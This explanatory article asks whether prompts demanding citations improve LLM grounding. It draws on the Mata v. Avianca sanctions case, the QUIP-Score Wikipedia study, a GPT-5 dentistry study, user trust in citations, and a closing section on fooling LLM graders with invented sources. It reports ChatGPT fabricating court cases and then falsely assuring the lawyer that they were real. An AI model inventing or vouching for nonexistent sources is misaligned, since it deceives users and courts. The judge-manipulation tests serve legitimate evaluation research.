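# Whether Prompts That Demand Rigorous Evidence Improve Grounding or Only Surface Form

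## What a demand for evidence asks of a language model

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes by predicting which words come next. People who ask one a factual question often add an evidence demand, which is an instruction to cite peer-reviewed research, support every claim or be rigorous. Evidence demands tend to change the answer's surface form, which is everything a reader can see without opening a source, including citations, formatting, length, hedging and academic tone. Grounding is the support that an identifiable source gives to the answer's claims, and an answer can change a good deal in surface form without gaining any. To test whether evidence demands improve grounding, researchers often use a prompt-only intervention, which changes the wording of the prompt but not the model, its training, its tools or any supplied documents.

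The best-known failure of a demand for evidence arose in a federal lawsuit in New York. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and in January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air carriage. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, looked for cases showing that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine.

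Judge Kevin Castel reviewed the chat history prompt by prompt in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* of 22 June 2023. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the defendant's bankruptcy suspended the time limit. The reply described the law in general terms, included the caveat that the answer depended on the country of the lawsuit, and then asserted the conclusion Schwartz wanted without citing a case. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings in federal cases, and more cases. "The chatbot complied by making them up," Castel wrote. Six of the decisions submitted to the court did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which was attributed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

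Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT answered that the cases were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the standard legal databases. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. In one affidavit he suggested that the answer had reassured him before he filed, but in a later declaration he said he had asked after the court threatened sanctions. ChatGPT also supplied text for the missing opinions. *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces his request to see the *Varghese* opinion and the start of the reply, "Certainly!" ChatGPT then gave him an excerpt. When the court ordered copies of the decisions, Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca swore to an affidavit with such excerpts attached. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty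 on the two lawyers and their firm.

Every one of Schwartz's requests was reasonable as a request to a colleague with a library. ChatGPT satisfied each of them in form.

### Five checks on a cited claim

A reader can ask five questions about a claim. Does it cite a source (presence)? Is the source real (existence)? Does the source support the claim (support)? Did the model rely on the source (use)? Is the claim correct (truth)? Schwartz's central claim, that a defendant's bankruptcy suspends the Convention's two-year time limit, can fail any of these tests.

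ChatGPT's first reply gave no citation for the claim, so the claim failed on presence. If *Varghese* is cited, with its volume and page number, the claim passes on presence but fails on existence. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that the court had issued no such ruling. If the citation is instead *In re Rimstat*, which the fake opinion cites, the claim passes on existence but fails on support, because *Rimstat* is a real Seventh Circuit decision that concerns sanctions for attorney misconduct and does not discuss the bankruptcy stay.

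Two hypothetical versions of the case illustrate the last two failures. Suppose first that a real opinion did hold what Schwartz hoped, and that ChatGPT cited it. The claim would have support, but the opinion would have played no part in producing the answer. ChatGPT had already asserted the conclusion when Schwartz told it to argue for it, before any case came up. This is post-rationalisation, and the citation fails on use even though a reader who opens the source will find nothing wrong. Suppose instead that ChatGPT had read the opinion first and drawn the claim from it. The claim could still be false if a higher court had reversed the decision or the judge had misread the treaty.

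An answer can pass a later check and fail an earlier one. For example, a correct claim can carry a fabricated reference, meaning a citation to a work that does not exist, so the reader cannot use the source to confirm the claim. The checks also differ in difficulty. Anyone can see whether a reference is present. Confirming that the cited work exists takes a database lookup, and confirming that it supports the claim takes reading it. Judging whether the claim is true may take expertise, and readers generally cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model used the source.

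An early DeepMind system shows the difference between support and truth. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions from Google Search results and attach a quotation to each answer. The researchers could restrict the model's output so that every quotation matched the retrieved page word for word, which ensured that the quoted text existed. Human raters then judged whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable and on-topic reply, and "supported", meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. GopherCite met both standards 80% of the time on a filtered set of fact-seeking questions and 67% of the time on a set that called for explanations.

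Menick and colleagues then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and concluded that not every claim with supporting evidence is true. GopherCite could pick misleading passages even from authoritative collections, and it had no defence against bad sources, because its designers passed on whatever pages the search returned. These problems remained even though raters were instructed to mark an answer unsupported if they happened to know it was false, which made the label a partial check on truth. The model is four years old and its scores are out of date, but the gap is not specific to it, because any model that quotes sources can support a false claim by accurately quoting a page that is wrong.

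GopherCite also makes the use check easier to state. Menick and colleagues trained it so that answer and quotation would agree, and they are explicit that nothing guarantees the quotation is the reason for the answer. GopherCite writes the answer first and the quotation second, which splits the probability of the whole output into two factors:

P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(evidence | answer, question, c)

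Here c stands for the retrieved documents, which the model has in its input while it writes the answer and may well draw on. But the quotation appears only in the second factor, where the answer is already fixed.

### Citation precision and citation recall

For answers with many claims, researchers usually turn the support check into two numbers:

Citation precision = citations that support the claim they accompany ÷ all citations in the answer

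Citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims that need support

Studies differ over details such as how to score a claim with several citations. Precision, the share of citations that hold up, and recall, the share of claims backed by a citation that holds up, can move in opposite directions, so both are needed to judge the effect of a demand for evidence. Suppose an answer makes ten factual claims, five of them with one citation each, and four of those citations hold up. Precision is 4/5, or 80%, and recall is 4/10, or 40%. If the user then insists on a source for every claim, and the model attaches ten citations, one per claim, of which six hold up, precision falls to 60% and recall rises to 60%. More claims are supported than before, but each citation is less likely to hold up. Counting the citations would show only that their number had doubled.

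Neither number measures use or truth. The filing in *Mata* would have lost precision even without its fabrications, because Castel found that only *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, among the real authorities, supported the point it was cited for, though *Doe v. United States* did so in part.

### Why the form comes more easily than the content

Training adjusts a model to assign a higher probability to the word, or fragment of a word, that comes next in a very large body of text. The pattern of a reference appears constantly in that text. Any federal brief contains citations with two party names, a volume number, "F.3d", a page number, a court and a year, and a model that has learned this pattern predicts all of those briefs better. But a particular reference appears only as often as people cite that work, which may be thousands of times for a landmark case and once or never for an obscure article. DOIs,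 the identifiers that publishers give to journal articles, are a more extreme case because their opening characters are regular but the rest often can't be worked out from the title.

When a prompt calls for a reference that the model has not memorised, the citation format still largely determines what kind of detail comes next, such as a surname, a year, or a page number after the volume. The model fills in whatever details are likely given the topic. The same process produces the references it remembers correctly, so a reader cannot tell from the text alone which references were remembered and which were made up.

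*Varghese* is a good example. Schwartz said that the captions, the judges from the right courts and the detailed facts had convinced him the fake cases were real. Two of the three judges named on the opinion sit on the Eleventh Circuit. The docket number is real but belongs to another case, and the volume and page number belong to a third. The opinion's citation for *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital* gives the volume, page, court and year of a real case, *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*, under the wrong name. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". The claim changes from wrongful death to an overbooked flight, the plaintiff's bankruptcy changes from one chapter of the code to another without explanation, and the text breaks off without a conclusion. Another fabricated opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.

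Asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real could not have helped much. ChatGPT was working closed-book, using only what it had learned in training. The question gave it no record to check, so even a confident yes was only another piece of likely text.

### How wording alone could improve grounding

A prompt that says "be rigorous" adds no facts. There are still four ways in which it might lead to better-supported answers.

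A demand for evidence might draw out knowledge that the model already has. A model learns about most topics from encyclopaedias, textbooks and forum arguments, and it can continue a text in the style of any of them. A prompt that leads it to write like an encyclopaedia may also make it more likely to state the facts an encyclopaedia contains. But no phrasing can recover information that the model did not retain from training.

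A demand for evidence might direct the model to text that the user has supplied. A model given a contract can answer from the contract or from its general sense of what contracts contain, and an instruction to quote the relevant clause first pushes it towards the contract. This instruction also reverses the order used in GopherCite, where the answer comes before the quotation. Quoting first makes it possible for the model to use the quotation when it writes the answer, but does not prove that it does.

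If the model has a search tool, a demand for sources may cause it to search when it would otherwise have answered from memory. The improvement then comes from retrieval, the fetching of documents into the model's input. Without a search tool, the same demand cannot trigger retrieval. Schwartz mistakenly believed that the model he was using could search.

Finally, the demand might make the model decline to answer or cite more often. GopherCite shows how abstaining can raise the share of good answers without improving any of them, although it declined when a learned quality score fell below a threshold, not in response to a prompt. When it declined the third of questions with the lowest scores, the share of its answers that were good rose from 80% to 90% on fact-seeking questions and from 67% to 80% on explanatory ones. Out of 100 fact-seeking questions, the user would get roughly 60 good answers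 and 7 poor ones instead of 80 and 20. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### What developers recommend and what researchers doubt

Companies that sell language models recommend quotations and citations as a defence against false claims. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, an undated page for developers, first recommends giving Claude permission to answer "I don't know", which the company says "can drastically reduce false information". For long documents, it advises having the model extract exact quotations before starting the task. It also suggests having the model check its draft for claims that no quotation supports and remove them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, repeats the advice to quote first and says that doing so helps the model focus on the relevant passages and ignore the rest.

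OpenAI gives similar advice. The sample prompts in its *Citation formatting* tell the model to cite only retrieved sources that directly support the text, never to invent a source identifier and, when the developer has supplied the documents, to cite only those. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* asks developers to define which claims need support, how much evidence is enough, and what the model should do when evidence is missing. It allows another search when an important claim lacks support, but not just to add citations for inessential details. OpenAI's newer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, has no section on citations.

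Almost all of this depends on the model having text to work from. The instruction to cite only the supplied documents would have ruled out what Schwartz asked for. For closed-book questions, the guides mostly advise restraint. Anthropic recommends giving the model permission to admit ignorance, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* includes a line forbidding the model to make up figures or outside references when it is unsure.

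The guides report few measurements. One partial exception is Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, which recommends telling the model, on long unattended tasks, to check every statement about its progress against a tool result from the same session. Anthropic reports that this "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports" in its own testing, but it gives no figures, and the model in these tasks has a complete log to check against. There is less doubt that wording can affect whether citations appear at all. Anthropic's documentation for its built-in citations feature notes that a model asked for a structured answer is unlikely to cite unless the prompt calls for citations within that structure.

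Sceptics argue that asking a model for citations produces citations, but that grounding has to come from somewhere else. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) makes a version of this argument about legal work. Verma distinguishes fabrication, which a database lookup can catch, from misrepresentation, where the case is real but does not support the point, and considers misrepresentation the greater danger now. When Verma told models to verify that the cited page itself supported the claim, they caught more bad citations but also rejected more sound ones, becoming "more skeptical overall, not more selective". Verma concludes that prompting alone is an unreliable way to verify support.

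That experiment had models check citations rather than write them, so it bears only indirectly on answers. Its verdict is also harsher than some of its figures warrant. On court opinions, the stricter prompt led Claude Opus 4.6 to catch 15 percentage points more of the wrong page references while raising false alarms by one point, which looks like a gain in selectivity. Verma also accepts that the plainer prompt had not elicited page-level checks at all, so the wording did change what the models did with the text.

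The two camps therefore agree on more than their slogans suggest. Neither defends asking a model for references from memory, and Menick and colleagues, who built a system to produce citations, described citation as "only one part of an overall strategy" for trustworthiness. The camps disagree about how reliably an instruction can get a model to support its answer once it has documents to draw on. Without documents or search, only the first of the four routes, drawing out what the model already knows, could make the answer itself better supported.

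## Asking for answers "according to Wikipedia"

An early experiment at Johns Hopkins University provides the strongest evidence that wording alone can draw out information a model already contains. *According to* (Weller, Marone and colleagues, 2023) tested whether phrases like "according to", which journalists use to attribute claims, would lead a language model to repeat more of what it had memorised from a trusted source. The main source was Wikipedia, which is probably in most models' training data.

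They added different endings to the same questions and compared the answers. The null prompt was the question alone. Eight grounding prompts pointed the model to Wikipedia, ranging from "Answer according to Wikipedia" to an instruction to visit the site and find direct quotes, which a model without a browser cannot do. Of the three anti-grounding prompts, one named Reddit as the source, one named GitHub, a site for sharing code, and one forbade any information from Wikipedia. If adding any sentence made a model quote more, the anti-grounding prompts would have raised the score too.

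The questions came from four collections: Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia websites), HotpotQA (questions that take two steps of reasoning) and ELI5 (requests for simple explanations on Reddit). Answers to the first three are a few words long, too short to measure copying, so the researchers had the model add an explanation and scored that instead. The models ranged from 220 million to 175 billion parameters and included ChatGPT, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and the open models Koala, GPT-J and FLAN-T5. GPT-4 answered only the ELI5 questions, because of cost. All these models are now more than three years old.

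### Measuring copied text

To measure copying, Weller and colleagues devised the QUIP-Score, short for Quoted Information Precision. For an answer Y and a reference corpus C:

QUIP(Y; C) = n-grams in Y that occur in C ÷ all n-grams in Y

An n-gram here is 25 consecutive characters, including spaces and punctuation, or about five words. The n-grams overlap, so a text of 67 characters contains 43 of them, one starting at each of the first 43 characters.

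Suppose the corpus contained only this invented sentence: "The Velm is a river in northern Orsia that flows into the Grey Sea." An answer that repeats it exactly scores 43/43, or 100%, because all 43 of its 25-character runs match. Changing "Grey Sea" to "Blue Sea" makes the answer false, but only the nine runs that include part of the changed word stop matching, so the answer still scores 34/43, or 79%. The answer "In the north of Orsia, the Velm runs down to the Grey Sea" is true but scores zero, because it shares no 25-character run with the original.

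The score measures quotation well. Complete Wikipedia pages averaged 99.9%. Documents sampled from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, averaged 17.0%, so some overlap with Wikipedia is normal in any English prose.

### What the prompts changed

The table gives ChatGPT's results in per cent for the null prompt, four of the grounding prompts and all three anti-grounding prompts. Exact match is the share of short answers that match a reference answer.

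| Text added to the question | Natural Questions, QUIP | HotpotQA, QUIP | ELI5, QUIP | Natural Questions, exact match | TriviaQA, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 28.3 | 24.1 | 32.9 | 77.8 |
| "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." | 37.0 | 30.4 | 28.0 | 33.9 | 76.6 |
| "Respond by using information from Wikipedia in your response." | 35.3 | 29.9 | 26.3 | 32.9 | 76.3 |
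| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3 | 29.2 | 26.5 | 34.8 | 78.8 |
| "I found some results for that on Wikipedia. Here's a direct quote:" | 33.8 | 28.1 | 27.2 | 27.6 | 70.1 |
| "Respond by using information from Reddit in your response." | 26.5 | 22.4 | 21.9 | 31.6 | 75.8 |
| "Respond by using information from Github in your response." | 28.2 | 23.2 | 24.3 | 32.4 | 74.3 |
| "Respond without using any information from Wikipedia in your response." | 32.0 | 26.8 | 24.7 | 32.0 | 76.9 |

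The most effective grounding prompt raised the QUIP-Score by two to four points, and naming Reddit in the prompt lowered it by two to six. The effect on accuracy was less consistent. On TriviaQA, only "Answer according to Wikipedia" raised exact match, and the other seven grounding prompts lowered it. The prompt that announced a direct quote lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by more than five points on Natural Questions and nearly eight on TriviaQA, although it made ChatGPT copy slightly more on Natural Questions, raising the QUIP-Score there by a point.

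Weller and colleagues then ran the most effective prompt on other models and reported relative gains of 5% to 105%. The range runs from Koala on HotpotQA, where the QUIP-Score rose from 33.9% to 35.6%, to FLAN-T5 on ELI5, where it rose from 14.9% to 30.6%. However, the smallest models quoted no more with the grounding prompt than without it. A version of T5 without instruction tuning (training to follow instructions) also barely responded to the prompt, unlike the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5.

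The most encouraging accuracy results came from text-davinci-003. With a prompt that the researchers had chosen on a different model, its exact match rose from 24.3% to 29.3% on Natural Questions and from 68.2% to 71.8% on TriviaQA. The phrase may have drawn out knowledge that the plain question missed. But exact match also rewards brevity, so the prompt could have raised the scores just by producing shorter answers. GPT-J, for example, scored about 2% on TriviaQA because it wrapped its answers in phrases such as "the answer is".

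The short answers from Koala and FLAN-T5 did not change. These models could not reliably produce an answer and an explanation together, so the researchers first asked for the answer, without mentioning Wikipedia, and then asked why it was true, adding the grounding prompt only to this second question. On TriviaQA, FLAN-T5's QUIP-Score rose from 18.6% to 26.6% while its accuracy stayed at 31.5%. About two thirds of its answers were still wrong, and their explanations now contained more of Wikipedia's wording. ChatGPT had the grounding prompt from the start, but it also wrote its answer before its explanation, so the copied text that raised its score could not have informed the answer.

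The effect extended beyond Wikipedia. When Weller and colleagues told ChatGPT to answer according to PubMed, the index of biomedical literature, its overlap with PubMed rose from 54.1% to 59.6% on one set of research questions, and its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 49.6%. On US tax cases, when the prompt named the tax code, overlap with the code rose from 4.4% to 13.3% and accuracy from 52% to 55%.

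### From copied words to supported claims

Weller and colleagues call a text grounded if it is an exact quotation from the corpus. They acknowledge that this definition is narrow and that their score misses paraphrase. The definition is also looser than it sounds, because an answer assembled from five-word fragments of unrelated articles can still score well. Of the five checks, a high QUIP-Score comes closest to showing support, but it is not enough to establish it. The tool behind the score records only whether a run of characters occurs somewhere in Wikipedia, so it cannot tell a reader which page the text came from.

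In one of their examples, GPT-J had to complete Smokey Bear's slogan, "Remember, only you can...", which ends with "prevent forest fires". Under the grounding prompt, the model answered "Only you can remember" and explained its answer with a passage about how human memory works. This explanation overlapped more with Wikipedia than the one it gave under the null prompt. The copied phrases may well have been accurate, but they had nothing to do with the question.

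Part of the evidence for QUIP-Score comes from a manual check. The researchers sorted answers to Natural Questions into four bands by score, drew 50 from each and looked for hallucinations, meaning false or invented content. Hallucinations appeared in 20%, 22%, 12% and 6% of answers, from the lowest band to the highest. Heavy quotation was associated with fewer hallucinations, but all of the improvement came at scores above 50%, and ChatGPT's average score rose only from 32.8% to 37.0%.

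The correlation may also be partly due to how well known the subject is. QUIP-Scores were higher when the people or things in a question and its answer often appeared together in the training data, and models are also more accurate on those questions. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) similarly found that questions whose wording was common in the training data drew fewer hallucinations on average. A model can therefore quote more and answer more accurately on a well-known subject, such as Napoleon, without the quoting having improved its accuracy.

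Recent work on models that are given passages to answer from shows most clearly that more copying doesn't always mean better answers. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report that in one set of human-labeled answers, 12.2% of the sentences models wrote themselves were unsupported, against 1.9% of copied ones. But when they trained Qwen3.5-9B with a reward for supported sentences, its answers became much less useful, even though nearly every sentence left in them was supported. The share of copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and exact match fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

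### What the two directions show

A better argument for the prompts is that some raised the score and others lowered it. Three prompts in the table differ only in the source they name. On Natural Questions, the version with "Wikipedia" scored 35.3%, "Github" 28.2% and "Reddit" 26.5%. Neither prompt length nor a general push towards seriousness can explain that gap. Weller and colleagues conclude that models can increase or decrease grounding on request.

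The gap could still reflect a change in how the model wrote rather than in the facts it gave. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of that year ordinary writing tasks and looked for passages of at least 50 characters that already existed online. Such passages made up 7% to 15% of the text, depending on the model, but over 27% when the task was an encyclopaedia entry. When the models wrote news articles, the overlap was almost twice as high for events in their training data as for later events, so some of it came from memory of particular texts and not from style alone.

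Replacing "Wikipedia" with "Reddit" in the prompt lowered the QUIP-Score on Natural Questions by nearly nine points and exact match by little more than one. The small drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the model changed sources, because many of the same facts appear on both sites. The prompt that forbade Wikipedia is better evidence. It lowered the QUIP-Score by less than a point on Natural Questions and slightly raised it on ELI5, but a model that could choose its sources at will should have produced a larger drop.

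Later work also found that prompting controls copying imprecisely. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) told Tulu3-8B, an open model, not to reproduce its training data verbatim. This reduced requested quotation more than unwanted copying. The model's success at reciting famous books and poems on request fell from 28.0% to 17.3%, while overlap with the training data in its creative writing fell only from 8.7% to 8.4%. The researchers then trained the model to respond to a label that switched copying on or off. The trained model recited the requested text 27.5% of the time with copying on and 10.5% with copying off. It also copied less in creative writing with copying off.

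Prompts can therefore shift a model's wording towards a named source. They may sometimes also change which facts it recalls, but this is much less certain. Text-davinci-003's higher accuracy is the best sign that they do.

### Training models to quote and tracing what they write

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. In the closest thing to a replication, *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) at the same university ran the most effective grounding prompt on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model. The QUIP-Score rose from 34.9% to 36.2% on Natural Questions and from 26.8% to 28.0% on ELI5, relative gains of under 5%. The answers were also 12% and 26% longer, so the amount of text with no match in Wikipedia probably increased too.

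Training had a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, paired answers of similar length, and trained the model to prefer the one in each pair that quoted more from Wikipedia. Its score on Natural Questions reached 54.5%, with almost no change in the length of its answers. On TruthfulQA, the collection of common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, although the model became somewhat more likely to decline to answer. In one example, the original model named LeBron James as the player with the most NBA MVP awards, and the trained model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar.

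A reader given a quotation from Wikipedia still has to find the page. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to cite documents from their own training data without retrieval. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that leaves the model unchanged and searches its training data after it has answered. The tool works with the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all their training data. In about four and a half seconds, it finds the longest passages of an answer that appear word for word in 4.6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of training text, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows the documents containing them. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a user could open a matching document and often follow it to the original web page.

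OLMoTrace provides the page that a QUIP-Score leaves out, so a reader can judge whether that page supports the claim. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the match itself as supporting evidence or as a cause of the answer. The same sentence may occur in hundreds of documents, and the model may have learned the fact from other documents that word it differently. Running the Wikipedia and Reddit prompts on an OLMo model would show where the copied phrases occur, but not which of those pages, if any, the model used.

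## Asking for peer-reviewed citations, and how readers respond

A model can respond to a prompt that names Wikipedia just by changing its wording, but a prompt that asks for peer-reviewed research requires it to name particular works. Researchers at a dental college in Utah tried the second kind of prompt on GPT-5 in August 2025, the month OpenAI released it. Their paper, *Prompt Framing and Evidence Requirement for AI-Generated Educational Responses in Dental Education* (Hung et al., 2026), covers ten topics in cavity preparation (the drilling and shaping of a tooth before a filling), including removing decay, choosing instruments and talking to patients.

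They wrote four versions of each question. Two emphasised the patient's comfort and safety, and two emphasised the student's technique or exam results. In each pair, one version included the sentence "Please cite peer-reviewed dental research." This 2×2 factorial design covers every combination of the two factors, so researchers can estimate the effect of each. The team entered each of the 40 prompts once, in a new conversation on the free ChatGPT website, without browsing or other tools, so GPT-5 could not look up sources.

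Five dental teachers and students, all co-authors of the paper, then coded the answers. The table combines the patient-centred and student-centred versions, because the emphasis had little effect on these measures. The last column gives the agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Measure | Without the request | With the request | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
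| Answers containing citations | 5 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0.84 |
| Average length in characters | 3,129 | 5,097 | (counted by computer) |
| Hedging words per answer | 1.89 | 2.65 | 0.66 |
| Perceived factuality, from 0 to 3 | 2.64 | 2.78 | −0.16 |

When asked for peer-reviewed citations, GPT-5 almost always complied and never declined, although it had no way to look anything up. The request lengthened answers by 63%, or about 300 words. The difference in hedging was not statistically significant. Relative to length, hedging fell from about 4.2 words per thousand to 3.5.

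### Why the dental answers may be no better grounded

The raters recorded whether an answer contained citations but did not check whether the cited papers existed or supported the claims, so 19 answers full of invented papers would have produced the same result. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this and note that earlier studies had found fabricated references in ChatGPT's medical answers. Of the five checks, the experiment settles only presence. It also did not test use, and it addressed truth only through the raters' factuality scores.

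Those scores are weak evidence that the request made answers more accurate. Answers to prompts that asked for research scored 0.14 points higher, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.02). But the raters scored their impression of each answer without comparing it with a reference answer, and their impressions did not agree. Their intraclass correlation, which compares how much scores differ between answers with how much raters differ over the same answer, was −0.16. It falls below zero when the raters' disagreement is the larger of the two. The correlation may be low partly because nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, which left little variation to agree about. Even so, it should have been higher if all five raters had noticed a real improvement, so the difference in scores may well be due to chance.

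If the gap is real, two things other than better grounding could explain it. The rubric defined factuality as accuracy, completeness and clinical appropriateness together, and an answer that is 63% longer has more room to be complete. The raters may also have responded to the citations themselves. They weren't told which prompt had produced which answer, but a rater who guessed only from whether an answer had citations would have been right about 34 of the 40 answers.

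Another statistical weakness is that Hung and colleagues analysed the 40 answers as independent observations, although each topic supplied four of them. They warn that this may have made the results look more precise than they were. It could also have hidden an effect, because a comparison within each topic would have removed the differences between topics. The experiment covers ten topics in one branch of dentistry, with a single answer to each prompt. That is enough to establish a rise in citations from 25% to 95%, but not a difference of 0.14 points on a scale that the raters applied inconsistently.

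### How voters respond to citations

If citations did sway the dental raters, those raters were not unusual. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where visitors asked their own questions, read answers from two unnamed models with web search, and voted for the answer they preferred. The site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes between 18 March and 8 May 2025. The 13 models came from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI, and newer ones have since replaced them.

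To find out what voters rewarded, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of competitors from their wins and losses, much as chess ratings do. They added the difference between the two answers on a feature such as the number of citations:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βd))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, d is the scaled difference between their answers, and β measures how strongly that difference is associated with votes. For the number of citations, β was 0.209. If two models are equally strong, a one-unit advantage in citations raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. For length, β was 0.334, which gives a chance of about 58%.

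Miroyan and colleagues then checked whether the citations supported the claims. For about 800 conversations, they downloaded the cited pages and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label each one as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Irrelevant citations were associated with nearly as much of an advantage as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

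The researchers stress that these are correlations. Answers with many citations may also cover more of the question, and voters may have liked the coverage. Some of the citations labeled "irrelevant" were nearly relevant, with small mismatches such as a page on a related subject or a claim that went slightly beyond its source, which a voter would have had to open the page to notice. The labels came from a model, although human experts checked some of them.

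Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally won more often than similar models without reasoning even though they cited fewer sources, so voters were not simply counting references. Citations to technical sites, blogs and social media were associated with more votes, and citations to Wikipedia with fewer. The researchers read losing answers that cited Wikipedia and found that the articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events.

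Another comparison separates the benefit of searching from the appeal of visible citations. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in a general chat arena and hid the citations. Over 544 contests, voters chose the version with search 26% of the time and the version without it 28%, and the rest were ties. On factual questions, though, voters preferred the version with search (p = 0.012), so retrieval had improved those answers in ways they noticed without seeing citations.

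### Trust in relevant and random citations

An experiment can isolate the effect of citations, which votes on naturally occurring answers cannot do, by changing only the citations and keeping the answers the same. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online in March 2024 and invited each to ask ten questions on any topic. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences, and the participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

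The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five. Some participants with citations got "valid" ones, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer, and others got random ones taken from other people's questions. GPT-4 wrote the answer before the search took place, so even the valid citations had no influence on it. Those citations were on topic, but nobody checked whether the pages supported what the answer said.

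Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from zero to one citation was statistically significant, but the increase from one to five was not. Since the same model wrote all the answers in the same way, better answers are unlikely to explain the extra trust.

Ding and colleagues' figures only weakly support their further claim that citations raised trust even when they were random. In a regression that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, having citations added 0.394 points, and their being random subtracted 0.268. Random citations therefore had a net gain of about 0.13, which is hard to distinguish from zero given standard errors of about 0.09 on each coefficient. The analysis also treated some 3,000 ratings as independent, although each participant gave about ten.

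The drop in trust from random citations is hard to explain. Participants saw only a number in brackets, such as [1], and had to hover over it to see the web address. They checked citations this way in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10%. For those checks alone to lower average trust by 0.268 across all answers, trust in the checked answers would have had to fall by nearly three points. But checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55, and checking a random citation didn't noticeably lower a participant's trust in later answers. Some of the drop may therefore reflect chance differences between the groups.

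The low rate of checking is the more reliable result. It probably overstates how closely people looked, because hovering shows only the page's address. People who checked trusted the answer less. Ding and colleagues suggest that doubt leads people to check, which fits the data, but seeing a poor source could also cause doubt.

### AI graders and invented references

Developers often use a language model, called an LLM judge, in place of human voters. The judge picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer, and developers use the results to rank and train models. If a judge rewards references regardless of their content, training can teach a model to add references without improving its answers.

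Researchers call this preference authority bias, and early tests gave conflicting results about how serious it was. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) used a model to invent a book to cite for a given sentence, with a random surname, a year between 1990 and 2024, a title that matched the topic and a page number. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) cites work by Guiming Chen and colleagues, who found that graders took references as a sign of quality whether or not they were relevant, but it also reports a failed attempt to exploit this weakness. The researchers added genuine references to answers, first as a list at the end and then throughout the text. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, often called the references unnecessary and lowered the score because of them.

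Other labels can have a similar effect. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that graders favoured answers labelled as written in 2025 over answers labelled as from 1950. On one dataset, swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points and Gemini's by 4.

A grader can also choose a wrong answer, with or without a citation, because it does not know the right one. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) separate bias from ignorance by counting only the pairs that a grader judged correctly before they altered the worse answer. In their example, one answer says without a citation that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the other claims the opposite, citing volume 4 of an invented book, *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*. A grader that chooses correctly at first but switches when the citation is added is responding to the citation. Zhou and colleagues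 built 500 test pairs for each of 12 biases, ran them on 18 graders and found substantial bias overall, with large differences between graders.

The most recent test, published in October 2026, uses larger and newer models but has no such baseline. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took correct and incorrect answers to 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions. They had a Llama model add fabricated citations, institutional names and scholarly jargon to the incorrect answers, and left the correct ones plain. In a second set from TruthfulQA, they made the incorrect answers sound certain and the correct ones hesitant. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each grader chose the correct answer; guessing would score 50%.

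| Grader | Wrong answer sounds certain | Wrong answer has invented sources | Invented sources, with a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 78.8 | 90.6 |
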